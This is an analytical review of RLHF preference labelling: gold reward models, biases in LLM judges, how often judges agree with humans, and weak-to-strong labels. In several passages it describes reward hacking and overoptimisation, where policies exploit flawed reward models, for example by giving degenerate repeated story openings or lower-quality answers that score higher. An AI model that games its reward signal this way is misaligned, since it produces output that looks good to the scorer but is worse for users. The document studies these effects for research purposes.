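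*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) used an 8-billion-parameter reward model called Skywork as its gold model, and GPT-4.1 Nano for larger policies. In one summarisation run, the proxy reward model's accuracy on the policy's latest responses fell towards 50% as the policy moved away from its starting point. Measuring this with people would have required new human labels at every stage.

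When researchers use a gold model to compare a human-labelled dataset with a model-labelled one, the labels come from sources other than the gold model. The gold score then measures which dataset produces a policy closer to the gold model's own preferences. Gold scores for policies trained on weak labels also measure closeness to those preferences. In both cases, the scores reflect quality only to the extent that the gold model's preferences do.

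Suppose a careful labeller and a labeller who favours long responses judge the same pairs, and one policy learns from each set of labels. The gold score is true quality plus 0.5 for every 100 words:

| Labels | True quality | Average length | Length bonus | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2.0 | 150 words | 0.75 | 2.75 |
| Length-biased | 1.5 | 350 words | 1.75 | 3.25 |

The gold model ranks the length-biased dataset first by 0.5, although the policy trained on it is actually 0.5 worse. An ordinary accuracy test could miss this problem. If the two responses in most held-out pairs differ by 20 words, the length bonus changes the gap between their scores by only 0.1 and rarely reverses their order. The bias matters only after training has made one policy's responses much longer.

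### Biases that labellers and gold models share

A gold model can learn a bias from its training labels. The InstructGPT reward model learned from human labels, and people may pick a response that only appears to match what they want. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that its design cannot capture this mismatch between labels and intent. If a gold model learns from labels that favour fluent but wrong answers, it will give high scores to a policy that learned the same bias from a different labeller.

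Biases can also come from pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models built on Llama initially favoured words associated with agency, such as personal achievement, while those built on Gemma favoured words associated with communion, such as social connection. More preference data reduced the difference, but a clear gap remained after more than 630,000 preferences in one group of reward models whose training deliberately preserved more of the base model. A gold model and a prompted judge that share a base model could therefore agree because of biases inherited from it, rather than because of the labels.

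Some biases are common to many models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and prompted judges preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time. People often like structure too, so these figures alone do not prove a bias. Miscalibration exceeded 50% for vague and jargon-heavy responses, which is stronger evidence.

A common response is to use several gold models. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) averaged the scores of two, one built on Qwen3 and the other on Llama 3.1, which agreed on 91.4% of 444 test pairs. Judges from other model families agreed with the average about 85% to 87% of the time, so the results are unlikely to depend on the quirks of one family. But averaging cannot reveal an error that all the models make, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that even models from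 different providers may fail together.

Wang and colleagues also checked for length bias and found that the shorter response won 55.6% of their preference pairs. The gold model therefore doesn't simply choose the longer response, but it could still give a smaller bonus for length. The responses came from models with only 1 to 2 billion parameters, whose long answers may often ramble, and that could outweigh the bonus in most pairs. A stricter test would be to lengthen responses without changing their content and check whether the gold score rises.

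In the same experiment, proxy reward models scored responses from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations higher than the gold scores justified, compared with proxies from other families. A family bias of this size in a gold model could change the result of a close comparison between two datasets but could not explain a large difference.

Researchers can also compromise a gold model by using it to make decisions during the experiment. Ono and colleagues chose the settings of every training method by its win rate under the gold model, then reported win rates under the same model. This treats the methods equally but favours settings whose outputs the gold model scores highly. When Wang and colleagues used gold scores in training for some runs, they stopped treating those scores as neutral and used judges from the Gemma family as the main measure.

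### Unfamiliar responses

Optimisation moves a policy's responses away from those its proxy was trained on, and it may also move them away from those the gold model was trained on. The paper by Gao and colleagues illustrates the risk with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 sampling selected the correct answer, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-30,000 selected a statement that a pothole is a weakness in a road that lets water in and damages vehicles, which had a gold score of 0.55. The difference is small and this is a single case, but the gold model gave the better answer a lower score.

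In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used a gold judge that compares two responses instead of scoring each one. To build it, they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on pairs of stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the better one. The judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It labelled data for smaller judges, which provided the preference labels for policies that write stories. The 79% was measured on stories written by people, and the researchers note that it does not establish how reliable the judge is on the policies' stories.

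In one run, 94% of the stories from the policy's highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line. A judge that sees one pair at a time cannot detect repetition across prompts, and human labellers working the same way would miss it too, so this failure comes partly from pairwise comparison. Even so, a high gold score can hide a fault that any regular user would notice.

Raychev and colleagues also tested whether a second judge would confirm one of their main results. Their gold judge gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning. In seven of eight settings, it gave higher peak ratings to policies whose labels came from judges of that same type than to policies whose labels came from judges that reason first. In two of those settings, the gaps were 135 and 269 Elo points, which on the usual scale correspond to winning about 69% and 82% of direct comparisons. A different, larger Qwen model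 preferred the same policies in 17 of 40 comparisons (43%) and 25 of 40 (63%). The samples are small, and the second judge may be the one in error, but the result suggests that the size of an effect, and perhaps its existence, can depend on which model serves as the gold standard.

### A labeller that never disagrees

Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold score as chosen. A pair with nearly equal scores therefore received as firm a label as a pair with very different scores, although people would disagree about the close pair. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing labels at random according to the score gap, but this gave noisier results. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) used random labels in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, calculating the probability of each label from the gold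 scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. This reproduces the uncertainty of close choices, but a single score per response still cannot represent stable disagreement between groups of users.

Inconsistent labels also affect how overoptimisation looks. Dubois and colleagues trained policies on three kinds of labels and evaluated each group with the same kind of labeller:

- With human labels, win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued.
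- The same happened with labels from a pool of 13 prompted judges, a quarter of which the researchers flipped at random.
- With labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, win rates did not fall.

The single prompt was more consistent than people. Its labels differed from the majority of three of its other labels about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people. The researchers suggest that inconsistent human labels make the reward model worse and so make the fall start earlier. Gao and colleagues observed the fall with perfectly consistent labels, so inconsistency cannot be necessary for it. The GPT-4 runs may have stopped before their peak. In either case, an experiment with one consistent model labeller can lead researchers to overestimate how long they can safely optimise a policy on human labels.

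### Checks against fresh human ratings

Few experiments compare model scores with new human ratings of a policy's responses. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, call the difference between simulated and real settings an important concern. Because of the cost, they used GPT-4o instead of human evaluators in an additional test, so it shows only whether two models agree.

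*CogEvol* (2026), which presents a system that generates learning pages, compared human ratings of 128 pages with the model-based reward it uses as both training signal and benchmark score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings 0.25. The difference varies between pages because the reward gives zero to a page that fails a required check, while people give partial credit for the parts that work. Unlike a constant difference, this could change which of two systems ranks first.

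*AlpacaFarm* offers the most useful comparison, although its simulated evaluators are prompted judges and not a gold reward model. Across all the systems in the study, rankings from the simulation and rankings from people had a correlation of 0.98. Six of the systems had no training on the study's preference labels, so for these only the evaluator differed. The table gives their win rates against an older OpenAI model, Davinci003:

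| System | Simulated evaluators | People |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned on 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 7B without fine-tuning | 11.3% | 6.5% |

Both evaluators put GPT-4 far ahead of the base LLaMA model, and wide gaps like this account for much of the high correlation. They rank the two fine-tuned LLaMA models in opposite orders. This could be due to chance, since each figure has a margin of error of up to 1.8 points, but chance is unlikely to explain differences of 8 or 9 points between the evaluators on the same system. Policies trained on datasets that differ only in who labelled the pairs often have win rates closer together than that.

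## How closely do prompted language models match human labels?

When comparing two summaries, the best prompted models choose the same one as a human labeller almost 80% of the time, about as often as two people agree. In open conversation, the rate is usually around 70%. Both rates depend heavily on the prompt and on which pairs the test includes.

### How a judge turns a prompt into a label

Lee and colleagues used three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model as judges: Extra-Small (XS), Small (S) and Large (L). They labelled each pair in five steps:

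1. They wrote an instruction. The "base" version essentially asked which response was better, while the "detailed" version resembled the guidelines that human annotators receive.
2. In some runs they added worked examples, each with two responses and the correct choice.
3. They added the pair to label, with the responses numbered 1 and 2, and ended the prompt with a cue such as "Preferred Response=".
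4. They read off the probabilities that the model gave to "1" and "2" as the next token, and rescaled them to sum to 1.
5. They swapped the two responses, repeated the process and averaged the results.

In runs with reasoning, the model first wrote an explanation of which response was better. For summaries, the prompt listed coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality as criteria. The researchers then added this explanation to the prompt and read off the probabilities as before.

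The order of the responses is swapped because judges have a position bias, a tendency to choose a response for its place in the prompt. Suppose a judge gives response A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when A comes second. The judge prefers the first response both times, but it gives A 0.9 in first place and B only 0.6. The average for A is 0.65, so A gets the label. Averaging cancels a constant bias towards one position, but it requires running the judge twice for each comparison.

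Lee and colleagues measured the bias by counting how often a judge chose the same position in both orders:

| Judge | Agreement with people on summaries | Same position chosen in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 XS | 62.7% | 56% |
| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% |
| PaLM 2 L | 78.0% | 18% |

The direction of the bias also varied by model. When they stuck to one position, the large model chose the first 94% of the time, while the two smaller models chose the second 91% and 99% of the time. A correction that suits one model could therefore make another worse.

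A rough calculation suggests that position bias accounts for nearly all of the gap in agreement between the small and extra-small models. It assumes that averaging does no better than a coin toss on pairs where the judge chose the same position in both orders. To produce the overall rates, the large model must then agree with people on 84% of the remaining pairs, the small model on 80% and the extra-small model on 79%. The calculation probably overstates the effect of position bias, because the extra-small model may be consistent mainly on pairs with an obvious winner, where any judge would do well.

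### Instructions, reasoning and examples

The wording of the prompt mattered less than the size of the model. The table shows PaLM 2 L's agreement with people under some of the prompts that Lee and colleagues tried:

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Base, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Base, reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
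| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, eight examples | 69.8% | not tested | not tested |

Each task had 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, so each agreement figure has a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points. Reasoning raised agreement by more than a point on all three tasks with the base instruction, but it added almost nothing on the two conversation tasks with a detailed instruction.

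Adding worked examples to the prompt often lowered agreement with human labels. With eight examples, agreement on summaries fell by almost eight points. To check whether they had chosen a bad example, the researchers tried ten different single examples with the base prompt, and the best only equalled the 76.1% they got with none. They suggest that the model already understood the task and that the examples distracted it. Examples did help with harmlessness, which may have been because they showed what the crowdworkers counted as harmful, something a short instruction doesn't specify.

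### Is 78% as good as a person?

Lee and colleagues compare their judge's 78% with a human agreement rate of 73–77% on the same dataset and conclude that the judge performs well. But for summaries, they kept only pairs that the human labeller had rated with high confidence (1, 2, 8 or 9 on the nine-point scale). The human rates, which come from Stiennon and colleagues, were not filtered by confidence.

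The judge therefore had easier pairs. Even Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons, compared with about 80% of the easiest. Suppose people agree on 83% of the pairs they are confident about and 63% of the rest, with equal numbers of each. Their overall agreement would be 73%, and a judge that scored 78% on the confident pairs would be five points worse than a person. The real difference between the two groups could be smaller, but only a second human label on the same filtered pairs would show how often people agree on them. The 78% is also the highest score among eleven prompts tested on the same pairs, so it is probably slightly inflated.

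The filter applied only to summaries, so the lower figures for conversation do not show that conversation is harder for the judges. People also agree with each other less often about conversation.

Ties can distort the comparison in a similar way. Many papers cite a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues for the claim that strong model judges agree with people on more than 80% of general chat comparisons. *MindTailor* (2026), which tests models that give emotional support, cites the same study as finding that people agreed with each other about 81% of the time without ties, but only 63% when a tie counted as a third possible answer. *MindTailor* found the same pattern between pairs of model judges, which agreed 82% to 91% of the time without ties and 66% to 76% with them.

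Dubois and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *AlpacaFarm*, where people and models judged the same pairs of responses. The models predicted the majority choice of three crowdworkers about as well as another crowdworker did. The other crowdworker matched the majority 66% of the time, the pool of 13 simulated annotators 65%, and the best single GPT-4 prompt 68%. These rates are low partly because both responses in each pair came from the same small model, so many pairs were probably close in quality.

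### Why AlpacaFarm added noise

A labeller can agree with people as often as another person would and still produce labels that affect training differently. Training on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, for example, did not reproduce the overoptimisation seen with human labels. Dubois and colleagues explain that these labels are consistent, which makes them very easy for a reward model to learn.

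To make the simulation more realistic, they combined two sources of variation. The 13 annotators used three different OpenAI models with various prompts. During training, the researchers also replaced half of the labels with coin tosses, which reverses a quarter of them on average. They measured the variation by how often one label differed from the majority of three others:

| Labeller | Differs from the majority of three |
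|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 10% |
| Pool of 13 | 26% |
| People | 35% |
| Pool of 13 with coin tosses | 43% |

Overoptimisation was strongest with the pool and the coin tosses together, but it also seemed to appear with the coin tosses alone. This supports the idea that random label errors make overoptimisation start sooner.

The added noise reduces agreement with people. If a labeller matches the human majority on 65% of pairs and a quarter of its labels are then reversed at random, its agreement falls to $0.65 \times 0.75 + 0.35 \times 0.25 = 57.5\%$. The noisy labels therefore agreed with people less often than the labels without added noise, even though they better reproduced the course of training on human data.

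Voting among model labels removes random variation, but the results still differed substantially from human labels. The majority of four labels from the pool differed from the majority of four human labels on 38% of pairs, and one of the best GPT-4 prompts differed on 33%. Some of this disagreement arises because four human votes do not give a stable majority on close pairs. The rest suggests that the models' preferences differ systematically from the crowdworkers'.

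### Rating each response or choosing between them

A judge can also rate each response separately, and the researcher then marks the higher-rated one as chosen. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, compared the two methods with ten judges on about 1,000 human-labelled pairs per task. The results for four of the judges were:

| Judge | Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
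|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Rating | 79.3% | 74.3% | 81.6% |
| | Choosing | 72.8% | 68.1% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4 | Rating | 76.1% | 73.8% | 79.1% |
| | Choosing | 72.9% | 73.7% | 55.6% |
| Qwen2 72B | Rating | 75.0% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| | Choosing | 71.4% | 71.2% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | Rating | 67.3% | 72.1% | 61.9% |
| | Choosing | 65.7% | 66.4% | 61.4% |

Rating gave higher agreement in all 28 combinations of judge and task for which He and colleagues report both figures. One likely reason is that a judge that sees only one response at a time cannot favour a response because of its position.

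The way He and colleagues handled position bias also makes asking for a choice look worse than it needs to. They calculated agreement in each order and averaged the two rates, whereas Lee and colleagues averaged the probabilities and then made one choice. In the earlier example, the judge gave response A a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other. If people preferred A, averaging the probabilities counts the pair as a full match, but averaging the agreement rates counts it as half a match. A developer who follows Lee and colleagues' procedure should therefore lose less by asking for a choice.

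The very low figures for choosing the less harmful response probably have another cause too. GPT-4 was barely above chance at 55.6%, yet the older PaLM 2 L reached 69% to 72% on harmlessness in tests by Lee and colleagues. The two tests used different samples from the same dataset, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The wording of the prompt may be responsible, or GPT-4 may tend to avoid endorsing either response when both are harmful. He and colleagues had to leave the Llama 3 models out of this task because their safety training caused them to give too many invalid answers.

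Rating creates a difficulty of its own, because a judge that answers in whole numbers will often give both responses the same score. Suppose it ties on a fifth of pairs and matches people on 79% of the others. Its agreement is 79% if the researcher drops the ties, but 73% if each tie counts as half a match. Lee and colleagues avoided most ties when they used ratings as a reward. They took the probability of every score from 1 to 10 and calculated the average:

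$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

A judge that gives a 60% probability to a score of 7 and 40% to a score of 8 rates the response at the weighted average, 7.4. This separates responses that would both round to 7, but the judge still has to use the scale consistently across responses.

### What training changes

A general prompt cannot convey everything about how a particular group of labellers chooses. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung et al., 2024) compared an untrained judge, Llama 3.1 8B, with versions of the same model trained on preference labels. The labels came from UltraFeedback, which contains 61,000 pairs of responses to general instructions. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the untrained judge matched 52% of the labels when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first. The trained reward models matched 73% to 74%.

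Mahan and colleagues describe their aim as matching human judgments, but the labels in UltraFeedback are AI feedback. The gap therefore shows how much a judge can gain by learning another model's labelling standard. A similar gap may well exist for human labels, but these figures do not measure it.

To train the judge, the team had it write explanations and verdicts for each pair, then sorted the explanations by whether the verdict matched the label. Fine-tuning on the successful explanations alone left accuracy almost unchanged at 67.4%. DPO, with successful explanations as the chosen responses and unsuccessful ones as the rejected, raised accuracy to 73.9%. The judge could already write the successful explanations, so it may have had more to learn from the unsuccessful ones.

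In one example, a user asked for two animal species that live in the ocean. One response listed dolphins and sharks, and the other listed sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge chose the longer list because it was more detailed. The judge trained with DPO also described the shorter answer as lacking depth, but chose it because the user had asked for two species.

Trained reward models lost their advantage on unfamiliar pairs. In a second experiment, Mahan and colleagues trained models on pairs about mathematics, code and logic. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model reached about 94% on held-out pairs of the same kind, compared with 69% for the untrained judge. But the reward model did worse than chance on the reasoning pairs in RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, while the untrained judge scored 76.6% and the judge trained with DPO 87.2%. The untrained judge did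 best on the rest of RewardBench, with 78%. A prompted judge is therefore a safer choice when the pairs to be labelled differ from any available training data.

The paper also reports that a vote over 32 sampled explanations improved accuracy, by 1.6 points on UltraFeedback. Lee and colleagues found that averaging over several sampled explanations lowered accuracy. Their baseline was an explanation built from the most probable token at each step, which may be better than a typical random sample and so harder to improve on.

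### Length and self-preference

People and model judges both tend to prefer longer responses. In *AlpacaFarm*, people did so 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%. A developer who replaced those people with the simulated annotators would probably get a similar push towards long answers. It is unclear from these figures how much of the preference is bias, because longer answers often contain more useful information. Individual simulated annotators may also have larger biases than the average suggests, since the pool included one GPT-4 annotator explicitly instructed to prefer long responses and another instructed to prefer short ones.

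Judges can also favour text they wrote. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which tests judges for a dental hygiene coach, summarises research that found this self-preference and later work that linked it to how familiar the text is to the judge. Wang, Du and colleagues measured a family bias of about 0.1 standard deviations in reward models. If two families write equally good responses and their scores vary independently, a bonus of that size raises the chance of choosing the judge's own family from 50% to about 53%. The effect in a prompted judge could be larger or smaller.

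The effect of self-preference on preference data depends on its cause. If a judge favours responses because they come from its own model family, the bias cancels when both responses come from the same policy, as they often do in fine-tuning. If it favours familiar text, the bias remains, because one response will usually be more predictable to the judge than the other. The policy would then learn to write more predictably.

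### Recent judges on different tasks

Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, tested three newer but fairly small judges on pairs of corrections to ungrammatical English sentences. The judges chose the better correction overall and also compared the two on grammar, faithfulness to the original meaning and fluency. The table gives their agreement with human labels:

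| Judge | Overall | Grammar | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 76.0% | 77.0% | 39.5% | 77.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.5% | 76.5% | 68.5% | 82.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 75.5% | 72.0% | 47.0% | 80.5% |
| Pairs on which all three agree | 83.1% | 81.9% | 56.1% | 84.2% |

Two of the figures for faithfulness are below chance. Ryu and colleagues describe the human labels in this dataset as judgments of edits and of whole sentences, with no separate judgment of faithfulness, so the figures may be low because people often preferred a fluent rewrite that strayed further from the original. When four annotators judged faithfulness directly on a small set of other pairs, the model judges' labels matched the annotators' consensus in 21 of 25 cases.

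Agreement among the judges also helped identify pairs on which people agree. At least three of the four annotators made the same choice on 62% of the pairs where the judges were unanimous, but on only 38% of the pairs where the judges split two to one. When at least three annotators agreed, their choice matched a unanimous label more often (24 of 31 cases) than a label on which the judges split (11 of 19), though that difference could be due to chance. Keeping only unanimous labels therefore gives cleaner data, but discards close comparisons from which a reward model could learn finer distinctions.

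Prompted models agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other when the question is narrow. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, Claude Opus 4.6 and six people decided whether a response broke a specific rule. The model agreed with individual people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. The difference could easily be due to chance, since there were only 90 comparisons between people. Preference labelling usually requires more judgement, because the labeller has to decide how much each of several qualities matters.

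Experts agreed with each other more than language models agreed with the human majority in a test of advice on user experience, or how easy a product is to use. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. With two equally common answers, 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6. GPT-5.4 scored 0.40 against the majority of human votes, partly because it rated advice too favorably, with a false positive rate of 43%. Adding a sentence to the prompt that asked for conservative judgments raised its kappa to 0.48, and the newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.59. Pairs of experts averaged 0.72.

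These numbers probably understate the gap because the models' scores measure agreement with a majority vote, while the experts' score measures agreement between individuals. A majority vote is usually less noisy than one person's answer. Lee and colleagues recommend trained human experts as the standard in high-stakes fields such as medicine, law and employment.

Adding more judges does not necessarily close such a gap. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families followed human ratings better than one large judge. But a panel did worse than a single trained judge on *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, where judges could choose either response or call a tie. The majority vote of eight untrained judges scored 47.9% and 50.4% on the two reported measures of accuracy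 against human labels, while an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with DPO on human preferences scored 50.5% and 55.8%.

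## How good are labels from a model trained on human labels?

A trained labeller can be far smaller than a prompted judge and still produce useful labels. In one experiment, policies trained on labels from a 125-million-parameter model scored about as well as policies trained on the original human labels, even though the two sets of labels disagreed on almost 40% of pairs. Experiments that measure reward model accuracy have given less consistent results.

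### A very small labeller

Tao and Li trained OPT-125M, their weak labeller, on part of HH-RLHF, the public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic's crowdworkers, and had it relabel the rest of the 100,000 training pairs for a larger model, the student. Both models first learned to imitate the chosen responses in their training pairs and then went through DPO. The labeller's implicit reward for a response therefore compares its probability before and after DPO:

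$$r_w(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_w^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_w$ is the labeller after DPO, and $\pi_w^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the same model before DPO, trained only by imitation (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). The reward measures how much DPO raised a response's probability, regardless of how probable the response was beforehand. If DPO raised the log-probability of one response by 3 and of the other by 1, the labeller chooses the first, even if it would almost never write that response. A model that writes badly can therefore still label well if it has learned which features people prefer.

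Tao and Li also trained a second student of the same size on the same pairs with the original human labels. The gold scores came from a 7-billion-parameter reward model built on Mistral. With OPT-1.3B as the student, the model trained on weak labels had an average gold score of 4.84, compared with 4.63 for the one trained on human labels and about 2.2 for the untuned model. With Mistral 7B as the student, weak labels led to a score of 7.90 and human labels to 7.19. Training on weak labels also gave slightly higher scores with other students, and on summaries of Reddit posts.

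The evidence that the two kinds of label perform similarly is stronger than the evidence that the weak labels are better. When Tao and Li repeated the OPT-1.3B experiment with five other splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. These variances imply a standard error of about 0.23 for the difference, which is larger than the difference. GPT-4 also compared the responses of five pairs of students, and the win rate was close to 50% each time. Each comparison used only 100 prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of about 10 points.

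The size of the labeller made little difference. Labels from OPT-1.3B and Llama 3 8B, trained in the same way, gave scores similar to those from OPT-125M, and labels from a prompted GPT-4 sometimes gave lower scores. Tao and Li conclude that a small model trained for the task can label better than a large model that is only prompted. Performance also stayed close to that of human labels when the labeller learned from only a sixteenth of the dataset, or about 6,000 pairs.

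### Where the weak and human labels disagree

The weak labels matched the human ones on 60.6% of pairs. This is only slightly below the rate of about 63% at which Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers, although that figure comes from a different and much smaller sample. Tao and Li used the gold model to compare the pairs on which the labels matched with those on which they did not. The gap in the table is the gold score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, averaged over the pairs:

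| Labels | Share of pairs | Gold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 100% | 1.52 |
| Weak | 100% | 1.23 |
| Weak, where they match the human labels | 60.6% | 2.27 |
| Weak, where they contradict the human labels | 39.4% | −0.36 |

The gap for the weak labels as a whole is the weighted average of the last two rows:

$$0.606 \times 2.27 - 0.394 \times 0.36 = 1.23$$

The human labels are the opposite of the weak labels on the disputed pairs, so the term for those pairs is added instead of subtracted, which gives a gap of 1.52. The gap for the weak labels is therefore 81% of the human gap. Reversing 39.4% of the human labels at random would give a gap of only $(0.606 - 0.394) \times 1.52 = 0.32$, or 21% of the human gap.

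Tao and Li infer that the weak labeller mostly errs when the two responses are nearly equal in quality. The average gap of −0.36 does not establish this, because large gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. One disputed pair, for example, had gold scores of 6.82 and 3.25. A test in which GPT-4 judged the same pair ten times provides better evidence. On average, 84% of its verdicts on a matching pair favoured the same response, compared with 66% on a disputed pair. In ten tosses of a fair coin, the more frequent side would come up 62% of the time on average, so GPT-4 showed almost no consistent preference on many of the disputed pairs.

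The gold model scored the weak labeller's choice higher in 44.3% of the disagreements. Tao and Li conclude that the weak labels were better than the human ones in nearly half of these cases, but that is true only if the gold model is always right, in which case the human labels are right in the other 56%. If the gold model identifies the better response in only 75% of the disputed pairs, and its errors are independent of the crowdworkers', the formula for agreement between two labellers implies that the human labels are right in 61%. If the gold model is right in only 60%, that figure rises to 79%. A gold model may well be that unreliable on pairs that GPT-4 can barely separate.

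Some of the disagreements also look like differences of taste. In the pair with scores of 6.82 and 3.25, the user asked which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The weak labeller chose a response that suggested kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage, while the crowdworker chose one that asked whether the user meant health benefits or nutrients. In another example, about smart electricity grids, the crowdworker again preferred a response that asked what the user meant. These choices were not necessarily mistakes, even though the gold model scored the direct answer higher both times.

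### Training on the disagreements alone

Tao and Li also trained OPT-1.3B on parts of the data, and on human labels that they had reversed at random. The table compares the gold scores of the resulting students with that of the untuned model:

| Labels used in training | Share of pairs | Match with human labels | Gold score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 100% | 100% | 4.63 | +2.41 |
| Weak | 100% | 60.6% | 4.84 | +2.61 |
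| Weak, matching only | 60.6% | 100% | 4.78 | +2.56 |
| Weak, contradicting only | 39.4% | 0% | 4.01 | +1.79 |
| Human, 39.4% reversed at random | 100% | 60.6% | 3.91 | +1.69 |
| Human, random part without reversals | 60.6% | 100% | 4.57 | +2.35 |
| Human, random part with all labels reversed | 39.4% | 0% | 1.53 | −0.69 |

The disputed pairs had little effect under either set of labels. A student trained only on the matching pairs scored 4.78. Adding the disputed pairs gave 4.84 with weak labels and 4.63 with human labels. These differences are small compared with the variation between splits, which helps explain why the weak and human labels produced such similar students.

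The experiment can nevertheless detect bad labels. Randomly reversing labels lowered the score to 3.91, almost a point below the score with the weak labels, although both sets matched the human labels equally often. In the earlier examples, random errors were less harmful than systematic ones because they left the order of the two responses intact. Here the random errors fell on all kinds of pairs, including those with an obvious winner, while the weak labeller's systematic errors were mostly on pairs where a wrong choice does little harm. Agreement alone is therefore a poor guide to how useful a set of labels will be.

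Most surprisingly, a student improved by 1.79 even when every label contradicted the human one. This may be partly because each student first imitates the chosen responses. The untuned model's responses scored about 2.2 on average, while even the responses that people had rejected averaged 4.23 across the dataset. The weak labeller's choices in the disputed pairs averaged 5.17. Imitating either kind of response should therefore raise the score, whether or not the labels are right.

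The last row of the table shows that imitating better responses does not guarantee an improvement. That student's chosen responses were the ones people had rejected. They were still much better than its own, but it ended up 0.69 below the untuned model. DPO apparently undid more than imitation had gained, because it pushed the student away from responses that scored 1.52 higher on average than the chosen ones. On the disputed pairs, the chosen responses scored only 0.36 lower than the rejected ones, so DPO probably did much less damage.

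Separating the two effects would require the score after imitation but before DPO. Tao and Li instead tested DPO without the imitation step, using the full sets of labels. This raised the score by 1.61 with weak labels and 1.55 with human labels, so the labels carry useful information of their own. But they did not run this test on only the weak labels that contradicted human ones, so the gain of 1.79 is weak evidence that the small model was right where people were wrong.

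The weak labels also did slightly better under two other gold models. One of them is built on Mistral 7B, like the original gold model, and all three are reward models, so they could share the kind of biases described earlier.

If most of a labeller's errors fall on close pairs, its confidence should help to identify them. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* gives more weight in training to labels the weak model is more confident about. It reports that this substantially outperforms using the labels directly, as Tao and Li did. Cleaner labels may not always help so much. In Tao and Li's experiment, removing every label that contradicted the human label changed the score by only 0.06.

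### How much of the gap does the student recover?

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) came to a less favourable conclusion about weak labels in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The OpenAI team wanted to know whether people will be able to supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model to stand in for the people. They trained this weak teacher on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger student on those labels. They also trained a copy of the strong model on true labels and used its performance as the ceiling for the student.

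Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{student}} - A_{\text{teacher}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{teacher}}}$$

where $A$ is accuracy on held-out examples. If the teacher is right 65% of the time, the student 66% and the ceiling model 75%, the student has recovered 10% of the gap. A student that merely equals its teacher recovers nothing, and one that equals the ceiling recovers 100%.

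On 22 language tasks with fixed answers, such as judging the sentiment of a text, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. The researchers also trained reward models on the human preference data behind ChatGPT. On this data, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the student was not much larger than the teacher.

It may seem odd that a student can beat its teacher at all, since it learns only from the teacher's labels. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that it must do so under certain conditions. Let $t$ be the true function, $w$ the teacher, $s$ the student, and $d$ the average squared difference between two of them. Then

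$$d(s,t) \le d(w,t) - d(s,w)$$

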